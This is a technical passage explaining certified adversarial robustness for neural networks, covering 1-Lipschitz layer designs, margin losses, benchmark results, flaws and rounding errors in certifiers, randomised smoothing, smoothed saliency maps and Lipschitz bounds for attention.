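Each round turns a singular value σ into 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. Starting from the spectrally normalised matrix above, the larger value stays at 1 and the smaller one goes from 0.33 to 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.9985. The starting matrix has to be small enough, because without the normalisation the first round would turn the larger value, 6.71, into about −141.

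When training a Parseval network, there is only time for a few rounds after each update, and further training on the ordinary loss moves the weights away from orthogonality again. The layers therefore end up close to orthogonal, but their norms can exceed 1. Anyone who wants to certify the network's predictions still has to measure the norms after training.

### Computing bounded weights from free parameters

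Most 1-Lipschitz networks build the bound into their layers. The optimiser adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into a layer that satisfies the bound. In the table, S is θ − θᵀ, and D is a diagonal matrix holding the row sums of the absolute values in θᵀθ.

| Method | Layer | Singular values of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ/‖θ‖ | largest is 1 |
| Björck | repeated rounds of the formula above | all approach 1 |
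| Exponential, used in skew-orthogonal convolutions (SOC) | I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + … | all 1 |
| Cayley transform | (I − S)⁻¹(I + S) | all 1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | θD^(−1/2) | at most 1 |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b) | the layer as a whole is 1-Lipschitz |

For the example matrix, S is [[0, −4], [4, 0]]. The exponential turns it into a rotation by 4 radians, or 229 degrees, and the Cayley transform turns it into a rotation by 152 degrees. The 3 and the 5 on the diagonal of θ don't affect either result. Neither formula can produce a reflection. The Cayley transform also can't produce a half turn because, as Luo and colleagues note, it misses every orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses some direction.

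AOL avoids both iteration and matrix inversion. In the example, both row sums of θᵀθ are 45, so AOL divides the matrix by √45 = 6.71 and gives the same result as spectral normalisation. For diag(3, 0.1), spectral normalisation leaves singular values of 1 and 0.03, but AOL scales each column separately and returns the identity. AOL makes every singular value 1 whenever the columns of θ are already perpendicular, which may be why AOL layers tend to become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

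SLL keeps the ReLU and still preserves the gradient well. With a single neuron, the layer is x − 2a ReLU(a·x)/‖a‖². It returns x unchanged when the neuron is off and reflects x in the plane perpendicular to a when the neuron is on. Both operations preserve length, so the skip connection prevents the gradient shrinkage that ReLUs cause in a plain stack.

These formulas run in every training step, and the gradient has to pass back through them. Anil and colleagues save time by using two or three Björck rounds per step and 15 or more at the end. In the example, three rounds leave the smaller singular value at 0.85, so ten aligned layers would keep about 20% of the gradient in that direction instead of 0.002%. After training, a program can compute and store the final weights once, so the layer runs as fast as an ordinary one.

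### Convolutions

A convolution is also a linear map, but its full matrix is far too large to orthogonalise directly. Li and colleagues build orthogonal convolutions from simple pieces. Each piece splits the list of channel values at every pixel into two perpendicular parts, leaves one where it is and moves the other to the next pixel. Every part of the input appears exactly once in the output, so the total length stays the same. Chaining several horizontal and vertical pieces gives a larger convolution.

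The set of orthogonal convolutions is split into many disconnected pieces, and gradient descent can't move from one to another. For 2 by 2 kernels with 64 channels, Li and colleagues' formula gives at least 8,450 pieces. They prove that doubling the number of channels solves this for the convolutions they construct, because a single piece of the larger set contains equivalents of all the smaller convolutions. Doubling the channels also quadruples the number of parameters.

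Another approach uses the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency. The Cayley transform can make each matrix orthogonal. The network then has to convert the image into frequencies and back at every layer, even after training.

The speed of these layers also depends on how they are implemented. SOC originally applied its series to every image, so it got slower as the series got longer. Boissin and colleagues instead compute the resulting kernel once per update. With their default orthogonal convolution, training on ImageNet is at most 13% slower than with ordinary convolutions.

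### Keeping the optimiser on the orthogonal matrices

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step would not keep them orthogonal. For example, a step from the identity to [[1, −0.1], [0.1, 1]] is almost a rotation, but it makes every vector 0.5% longer, and these errors would build up over thousands of steps.

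The optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that would stretch or squash the matrix. This leaves a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, which describes a rotation. The optimiser then multiplies the weights by the exponential of A, which is exactly orthogonal.

Computing a full exponential for every matrix at every step would take too long. But large networks need small learning rates, so A is small and a few terms of the series are enough. For a rotation by 0.03 radians in two dimensions, I + A + A²/2 lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. Hu and colleagues add more terms when A is larger, and replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch to remove the accumulated error. The extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update.

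This optimiser handles matrices but not convolutions, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that if a convolution treats each channel separately, wraps around at the edges and preserves all distances, its kernel can have only one non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Its activation takes the absolute values of a fixed share of the channels.

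### Losses that buy margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny certified radii, because its layers limit the slope but don't create a margin between classes. Certifying a radius ε requires the correct class's score to lead every other score by at least √2·ε, which is about 0.20 for the usual radius of 36/255.

The hinge loss, max(0, √2ε − M), penalizes an image when M, the correct class's lead over its closest rival, is less than √2ε. When √2ε is 0.20, a lead of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.15 and any lead above 0.20 gives a loss of zero, so training concentrates on images whose lead is too small.

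Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training is a smoother version. It subtracts √2Lε from the correct class's score before computing the usual cross-entropy loss, where L is the current bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Later versions also divide the scores by a temperature t and multiply the loss by t. With two classes, if the correct class leads by 0.5 before 0.2 is subtracted, the loss is 0.55 at t = 1 but only 0.005 at t = 0.1. At a high temperature, training therefore keeps pushing for larger margins on images that already meet the target. This helps at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

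Leino, Wang and Fredrikson took a different approach in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (GloRo, 2021). Their network has an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the highest that any other class could reach, relative to the predicted class, after an input change of length ε. Suppose the top two scores are 1.0 and 0.9, and the second class can gain 0.2 relative to the first. The extra class then has the highest score, 1.1, so the network abstains. If the top score were 1.2, the prediction would stand and be certified. Ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, trains the network to be both correct and certifiable.

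GloRo also computes a separate limit for each pair of classes, which is much tighter when the two classes have similar weights. Suppose the last layer's weights for two classes are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The layer's spectral norm is 1.34, so the general formula allows the gap between the two scores to change by up to 1.90 for each unit of change in the layer's input. The actual maximum is the length of the difference between the two weight vectors, which is 0.63.

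EMMA, a loss from 2023, adjusts the required lead for each image, so that the network needs a large radius against the class that is close instead of against all classes equally. The choice of loss depends on which radius matters, and the results below show how much difference it can make.

### Results from 2021 to 2026

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier 1-Lipschitz networks. The table gives each network's accuracy in per cent when trained without extra images. LiResNet keeps its slope low by penalising an estimate of its layers' Lipschitz constants, and BRONet builds orthogonal convolutions from reflections in frequency space.

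| Year | Network | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, certified at 36/255 | CIFAR-10, certified at 108/255 | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 | – | – |
| 2021 | SOC | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 | – | – |
| 2022 | AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 | – | – |
| 2023 | SLL | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 | – | – |
| 2023–24 | LiResNet | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
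| 2025 | BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Certified accuracy at the small radius rose by almost 12 points in five years. The AOL network from 2022 still has the highest certified accuracy in the table at 108/255, but its ordinary accuracy is more than 13 points lower than LipNeXt's.

The choice of layer matters less than the table suggests. Seven earlier methods, including Cayley, SOC, SLL and BRONet's reflections, reached certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 when trained with extra images from a generative model. The extra images alone raised BRONet from 70.6% to 78.3%. A larger LipNeXt trained with the same kind of extra images reached 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 81.7% certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five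 points of certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

Extra images also narrow LipNeXt's lead on ImageNet. With them, BRONet certified 40.7%, half a point less than LipNeXt, with 86 million parameters to LipNeXt's two billion. LipNeXt's advantage is clearer on unaltered images (57.0% against 52.3%) and at a radius of 1. A LipNeXt trained for that radius classified 41.0% of unaltered images correctly and certified 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet.

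Even a radius of 1 is small for a large photograph. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet input, shifts each value by about two-thirds of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

LipNeXt keeps improving as it grows. On 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers made no real difference. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, a network with four times as many parameters was more accurate on unaltered images but had lower certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 (43.3% against 45.9%), which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

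### Certifying every pixel

Segmentation networks assign a class to each pixel, for example to separate road from pavement. Each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own certified radius. But checking the pixels one at a time is too pessimistic, because an attacker has to flip all their classes with the same change to the image.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, take this into account. The scores of all the pixels form one long vector, and in a 1-Lipschitz network a change of length ε moves that vector by at most ε. Flipping pixel i uses up at least its certified radius Rᵢ, and the amounts add up as squares. An attacker can therefore only flip a set of pixels if

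Σ Rᵢ² ≤ ε².

Suppose an image has 100 correctly classified pixels, each with a certified radius of 0.05, and ε is 0.1. Any one of the pixels could flip, but at most four could flip together, because 4 × 0.05² = 0.1². When the radii differ, a program sorts the pixels from least to most robust and counts how many squared radii it can add before the total exceeds ε².

On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the 1-Lipschitz network certified 81.8% of pixels as correct at a radius of 0.1 and took about 0.1 seconds per image. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, reached 83.1% but needed about a minute per image. The gap was wider at a radius of 0.17, where randomised smoothing certified 84.8% of pixels and the 1-Lipschitz network 77.3%. Unlike the network's guarantee, however, the guarantee from randomised smoothing has a small chance of being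 wrong.

These radii are tiny for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly, moves each colour value by about a seventieth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The guarantees were also weak for finding polyps in images from inside the bowel. At a radius of 0.1, Massena and colleagues could guarantee only that the network would miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels.

### Errors in the certifier

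A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is flawed. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three exploitable flaws in the published GloRo code.

Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. This leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged. But with weights this small, a bug in the code's power iteration made it compute far too small a Lipschitz constant, and the program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

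The code also certified at every radius any output whose scores were all equal, although the slightest change can break such a tie. An attacker could search for an input whose scores were all zero and get a certificate for it. When weights were extremely small, rounding could also make the computed Lipschitz constant exactly zero.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above, and exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. On an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of test images, almost as many as the 95.76% certified by the GloRo code. However, it only handles fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

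Mistakes can also occur in the code for the layers. While testing their library, Boissin and colleagues found that the original code for an activation called HouseHolder lacked a factor of 1/√2. Each such layer could multiply distances by up to √2, so the proven limit for a network with ten of them was 32 instead of 1.

Their tests accept singular values that are off by up to 0.005 for some methods. If 32 layers each had a norm of 1.005, the product would be 1.17, and the certified radii could be 17% too large. It is safer to compute an upper bound on each finished layer's norm and divide the margin by the product of those bounds than to assume the limit is exactly 1.

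### Rounding in the network itself

Even the verified certifier assumes that the network computes with exact numbers, but real networks round after almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for cases where this rounding makes a certificate false. He found some for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He found none for the ordinary test images at the usual radii.

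An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases the small differences that separate the classes. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. The same attack produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10.

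A larger Lipschitz constant would not fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The network as it runs therefore has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant L for the gap between two scores and adds a separate allowance E for the worst rounding error anywhere within the radius ε. The method certifies a prediction only if its score exceeds each rival's by more than Lε + E.

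| Fully connected network, 32-bit | Certified robust accuracy with exact numbers | With the allowance | With the allowance tightened by a 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, radius 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST, radius 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because the allowance grows with the length of the input vector, which is about 207 times the radius for that dataset. The ratio is only 35 for a set of handwritten characters, on which the same architecture lost less than one point. Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that applies it.

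The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, because it rejects any network in which a layer's number of inputs times the relative rounding error reaches 1. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Hu and colleagues use to train LipNeXt, that happens at 256 inputs, and LipNeXt's layers have up to 5,792. Hardware often adds up the products in higher precision, which helps, but Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Converting the trained weights to 32-bit before certifying them avoids much of the problem, as long as the deployed network also runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

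## Smoothing a finished model or its explanations

Someone who can't retrain a network can still smooth its predictions or its explanations. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's predictions for noisy copies of an input. The result is a new classifier that can be provably harder to fool, though its predictions may differ from the original's. Smoothing only the gradient map that explains a prediction doesn't make the network harder to fool, because its predictions stay the same.

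### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. A program adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of the input, records the class that the network predicts, and repeats this with fresh noise. The class with the most votes becomes the prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the input shorter than

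R = (σ/2)(z_A − z_B)

can alter the winner. Here z_A and z_B are the vote shares of the top class and the runner-up, converted to positions on a standard bell curve. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, a share of 0.9 becomes 1.28 and a share of 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

Raising σ enlarges the radius only if the winning class keeps enough of its lead in the vote, and heavier noise makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got their best result at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, which certified 49% of images and gave an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At radius 3, the best σ was 1, which certified 12% and gave an ordinary accuracy of 44%.

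### Why the base model doesn't matter

Let p(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that vote for one class. For any direction, let t be the noise along it divided by the noise's standard deviation, σ. The slope of p in that direction is 1/σ times the average of v·t, where v is 1 for a copy that votes for the class and 0 otherwise.

For a given share p of copies voting for the class, the slope is greatest when the votes come from the copies with the largest t. This happens when the base model's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the chosen direction. The average of v·t then equals φ(z), the height of the bell curve at the position z that corresponds to p, so p can't change faster than φ(z)/σ.

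Converting the share p to the position z multiplies the slope by 1/φ(z), and the two factors cancel. The rescaled score z therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, even if the base model has kinks and very steep slopes. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves this for σ = 1 and any function with values between 0 and 1, so a program can also average predicted probabilities instead of counting votes. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) extends the result to networks that output features instead of classes.

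The radius follows from the same argument as for the margin. A change of length ‖δ‖ can lower z_A by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise z_B by at most the same amount, so the two scores can't meet before ‖δ‖ reaches R. The rescaling matters most when the vote is nearly unanimous. With σ = 0.5 and a top share of 0.999, a bound based on the raw share's steepest possible slope guarantees a radius of only 0.63, while the rescaled score guarantees 1.55. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't certify a larger radius, because a linear base model with the same shares would change its prediction just beyond R.

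### The price in samples

Nobody can compute a neural network's exact vote shares, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 new ones to estimate its share. They then replace the estimate with a lower limit that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and assume all the remaining votes go to a single rival class. The table shows the resulting radius for σ = 0.5.

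| Noisy copies | Radius if 90% vote for the class | Radius if all vote for the class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

Adding copies increases the certified radius most when the votes are unanimous, but even then the radius is limited and grows very slowly with the number of copies. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-50 and 100,000 copies took 110 seconds.

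Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of stating too large a radius, so about ten in 10,000 could be wrong. Brau and colleagues list this as a second drawback, since more confidence requires more computation. But cutting the risk to 0.001% would only reduce the largest radius in the table from 1.91 to 1.84.

Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the program declined to answer for 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%. An attacker can make the program decline by pushing the vote towards a tie, even without changing the winner.

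### Preparing an ordinary classifier for noise

The theorem holds for any base model, but the radii are useful only if the model classifies noisy images correctly. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a standard ImageNet input has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius of 0.64. Ordinary classifiers are not trained on such images. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 12.8% for one smoothing method without noise in training and 60.4% with it, at a radius of 0.5 in the 1-norm.

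Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base models on noisy images, which doesn't help someone who wants to smooth a finished model without retraining it. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) avoids retraining by putting a ready-made denoiser in front of a ready-made classifier. The denoiser is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The method finds the step whose noise level matches σ, uses the diffusion model to predict the noise in the image, and subtracts all of the predicted noise at once. The denoiser and the classifier together count as one base model, so the theorem still applies.

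Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, compared such methods on 500 ImageNet images. They also trained their own model to produce similar internal features for noisy and clean versions of an image. The table shows certified accuracy as a percentage. The two denoising methods used 10,000 noisy copies per image, and the others used 100,000.

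| Method | New classifier training? | Time per image | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | yes | 1 min 20 s | 67.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 19.0 |
| One-step denoiser | no | 3 min 52 s | 76.2 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 21.2 |
| Repeated denoising with extra votes | no | 52 min 20 s | 77.8 | 64.6 | 38.4 | 18.4 |
| Lei and colleagues' largest model | yes | 1 min 41 s | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |

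At radius 0.5, a finished classifier with a denoiser does almost as well as a specially trained model, but it falls behind at larger radii, probably because the denoiser makes bigger mistakes when there is more noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the cleaned image differs from the original by σ times the error in the predicted noise. They searched for noise that made this error most harmful to the classifier and fine-tuned the classifier on the results. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 62% to 74%, compared with 68% after fine-tuning on random noise. But they certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure has a standard error of almost five points.

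Networks with built-in slope limits have much lower accuracies, such as LipNeXt's 22.4% at radius 1, but they need only one pass per image.

### Fewer passes for a weaker promise

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the sampling with a quick test, such as whether the network's top score on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a separate collection of unlabelled images. They guarantee that, on average, an attack will flip the prediction and still pass the test for at most 5% of future inputs.

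On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary randomised smoothing certified 70.1% of predictions as stable, and 56.1% of images as both stable and correct, with 2,000 passes per image. The quick test certified 56.1% of predictions as stable with 51 passes per image, 50 to choose the class by vote and one for the test itself. Running the full procedure only when the quick test fails certifies 72.4% with an average of 829 passes.

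The 5% limit is an average over all inputs, so it doesn't have to hold for any particular image or class. It may be enough for a service that handles millions of routine photographs, but it is a poor basis for trusting the result for a single medical scan.

Other shortcuts avoid much of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* treats the network as linear near the input and calculates how the noise affects its output, which makes certification almost ten times faster. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based smoothing on ImageNet, but diffusion-based smoothing certifies more images.

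### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, uses the same noise for a different purpose. It computes a gradient map for each noisy copy of the input and averages the maps. Because averaging gradients gives the gradient of the average, the result is, apart from sampling error, the raw gradient map of a smoothed classifier whose score is the original network's score averaged over the noise.

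Averaging makes the map stable even where the raw gradient jumps. If the score's slope never exceeds L, the averaged gradient can't change faster than about 0.8L/σ. The function |x| reaches this limit. Moving x from −0.001 to 0.001 changes the raw slope from −1 to 1, but with σ = 0.1 the averaged slope changes by only 0.016.

### Softplus at explanation time

Averaging usually takes 10 to 50 gradient computations per map. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* proposes a faster method that needs only one forward and one backward pass. It replaces every ReLU with a softplus while computing the explanation and keeps the original network for predictions. A softplus β of about 1 worked well in the experiments, and the curvature theorem explains why a small β makes the map more stable.

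For a network with one neuron, the two methods are equivalent. The gradient of ReLU(w·x) is w when the neuron is on and zero when it is off, so its average over noisy copies is w times the share of copies in which the neuron is on. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with sharpness β, that share is a sigmoid function of w·x. The gradient of a softplus contains the same sigmoid. By the theorem, the averaged ReLU gradient equals the gradient of a softplus with sharpness β/‖w‖. The logistic distribution used here closely resembles a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1.7/β.

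Suppose w has length 2, w·x is 0.5 and β is 4. The input lies 0.25 from the neuron's crease, and the neuron stays on in 73% of the noisy copies, so the averaged gradient is 0.73w. A softplus with sharpness 4/2 = 2 gives the same gradient in one pass, because the sigmoid of 2 × 0.5 is also 0.73.

The theorem doesn't extend to deeper networks, although the two methods give similar-looking maps there. Both methods also undid much of the damage in manipulated images, and they remained substantially harder to manipulate than raw gradients when the attack targeted the smoothed map itself. One risk is that the softplus version of a deep network, which computes a different function, may predict a different class from the original. One extra check shows whether the predictions agree, and if they don't, the softplus version's map is hard to justify.

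Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, avoid this problem by keeping the original ReLUs in the forward pass and changing only the backward pass. There, each neuron passes on a fraction of the signal that depends on how far its input was above or below zero. They also leave out the part of the gradient that comes from changes in gates and attention weights. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, with three networks and five measures of explanation quality, their substitute gradient beat the ordinary one in 46 of 60 comparisons. Those comparisons include methods that average over noise or take several steps, so softening the ReLUs accounts for only part of the improvement.

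### What a smooth map can hide

A variation on the earlier sine example shows how smoothing can hide a real sensitivity, as Ross and Doshi-Velez feared. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂).

At x₂ = 0 the raw gradient is (1, 10), so x₂ looks ten times as important as x₁. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.003 shrinks the ripple's slope by a factor of 90. The averaged gradient is (1, 0.11), so x₂ looks almost irrelevant.

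An attacker who can move each feature by 0.0016 can shift the output by 0.01 through x₂ but only by 0.0016 through x₁, so the smoothed map hides the network's main weakness. When each feature moves by 0.1, x₁ shifts the output by 0.1 and x₂ shifts it by at most 0.01, so the raw map is the misleading one. Whether smoothing removes noise or evidence depends on the size of change the reader cares about.

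### Measuring the trade-off

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study a different kind of stability, namely how little a map changes when the network is retrained on different data. They prove an upper bound on instability that falls as the smoothing width σ grows. They also prove an upper bound on the loss of fidelity, meaning the map's distance from the raw gradient, and this bound grows in proportion to σ.

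To test this, they trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps of the same test images. Smoothing with noise at 15% of the pixel range increased the overlap between the 500 most important pixels in each map from 57 pixels to roughly 110 (from 0.061 to 0.122 as a share of all the pixels in either set).

Ye and Farnia also report the distance between the maps, but the overlap is better evidence. Averaging shrinks gradients, so two maps can move closer together just because both are fading. For a Swin Transformer and a ConvNeXt, two newer architectures, smoothing doubled the overlap of the top pixels but left the structural similarity of the gradient maps unchanged at 0.201.

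Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) look at the speckle instead in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They treat a gradient map as a sum of waves across the image and compute the average frequency, which is high for a grainy map and low for a smooth one. Averaging over noise weakens the high frequencies most, as it did with the sine. They call the resulting change in average frequency the explanation gap and use it as a rough measure of lost faithfulness. The table gives their results for small convolutional networks on ImageNette, in units of 0.0001.

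| Network and map | Average frequency | Explanation gap |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| ReLU, SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Trained with softplus (β = 0.9), raw gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Trained with softplus (β = 0.9), SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |

The raw map of the network trained with softplus was smoother than the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network, and it had no gap. This is a good reason to smooth during training when possible. On networks already trained on ImageNet, SmoothGrad made less difference, with a gap of 0.017 for a ResNet-50 and 0.001 for a vision transformer.

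A small gap doesn't prove a map is faithful. Moving every bright spot from the dog to the background would leave the frequencies unchanged, so the gap would still be zero. Raw gradients have no gap by definition, and they also count as perfectly faithful under the distance Ye and Farnia use. Neither measure can show that a smoothed map describes larger changes better than the raw one.

### When smoothing only the explanation is defensible

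Smoothing an explanation is most clearly justified when the deployed classifier already averages its scores over the same noise, because the SmoothGrad map is then the true gradient of the model in use. It is also reasonable for learning about the subject of the images, such as which part of a scan relates to a disease. Ye and Farnia argue that this kind of discovery requires stable explanations, whereas finding the cause of a particular error requires faithful ones. The raw gradient is therefore a better starting point for investigating an error or a possible attack. A smoothed map is not evidence that a network is robust.

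For other uses, a program can check whether the map describes the network at the chosen noise level. The averaged gradient gives the slopes of the straight-line function that best fits the network's scores over the noisy copies, so the program can use the map to predict the scores of fresh noisy copies and measure how much of their variation it accounts for. In the two-feature example, the map accounts for about 15% of the variation at σ = 0.003 and 99.5% at σ = 0.1. A reader could rely on it for changes of around 0.1 but not around 0.003, so anyone publishing a map should report both σ and this percentage.

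## Smoothness in transformers and language models

Matrices, convolutions and ReLUs each have a largest slope, and multiplying these gives an upper bound on the slope of a network built from them. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also contain attention layers, and the slope of a standard attention layer has no upper limit.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. An attention layer then replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence. To set the weights for one token, the layer multiplies that token's vector (the query) with every token's vector (the keys). A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1.

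### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Dot-product self-attention computes each score by multiplying two vectors that both come from the input, so doubling every input vector quadruples every score. The effect of changing one token's vector therefore depends on how large the other tokens' vectors are. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that the slope of this kind of attention has no upper limit in any p-norm.

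Their proof is easy to follow when each token is a single number and the score is the plain product of two tokens. Take the tokens 0, R and −R. All the scores for the zero token are 0, so it weights the three tokens equally and its output is 0. The slope of this output with respect to the zero token is

1/3 + 2R²/3,

where 2R²/3 is the variance of the three tokens. With R = 100 the slope is 6,667. Moving the zero token to just 0.01 changes its scores for the other two tokens to 1 and −1, and its output jumps from 0 to 57.5.

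### What bounded inputs change

The slope is bounded if the size of the tokens is bounded, as it is in practice because transformers rescale each token before attention. One common method, RMSNorm, gives every token of 768 numbers a length of 27.7 under its default settings. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the missing global constant is not a significant limitation, since a model's input space is finite. Kim and colleagues had already given the counterargument that a finite constant can still be far too large to be useful.

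Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large it can be. For n tokens of length at most R, the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where V is the matrix applied to the averaged tokens and A combines the query and key matrices. If both norms are 1 and R is 27.7, the bound is about 27,000 for 100 tokens and 270,000 for 10,000 tokens.

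The worst case does grow like √n, since Castin and colleagues constructed inputs that reach this rate. On ordinary text of up to 100 tokens, the slopes in BERT, an early language model, grew more slowly, at about the fourth root of n. At that rate, making the text 16 times as long would double the slope instead of quadrupling it. In the trained GPT-2, however, the slope sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because the size of its token vectors varied with the length of the text.

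Castin and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't depend on length, but it contains the exponential of 2‖A‖R². With the same numbers, it is about 10⁶⁷⁰, so dividing a layer's output by it would leave almost nothing. Vision transformers don't need a length-independent bound because they can cut every image into the same number of patches.

The rescaling step can be steep too. LayerNorm, the most common version, divides a token by the standard deviation of its entries, so its slope grows without limit as the entries become equal. Most programs add a small constant ε to the variance, which caps the slope at 1/√ε, or about 316 for the usual ε of 0.00001.

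### Changing the attention layer

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product in the attention score with the negative squared distance between the query and the key. A token whose key is far from the query then gets almost no weight, however large the token is. The table compares the slopes for the tokens 0, R and −R.

| R | Slope with products | Slope with distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
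| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

When attention uses distances in this example, the slope never exceeds about 1.65. The general guarantee requires queries and keys to use the same matrix, which keeps every token at distance zero from itself. The bound still grows with the text length n, roughly like log n in the infinity-norm and √n log n in the 2-norm.

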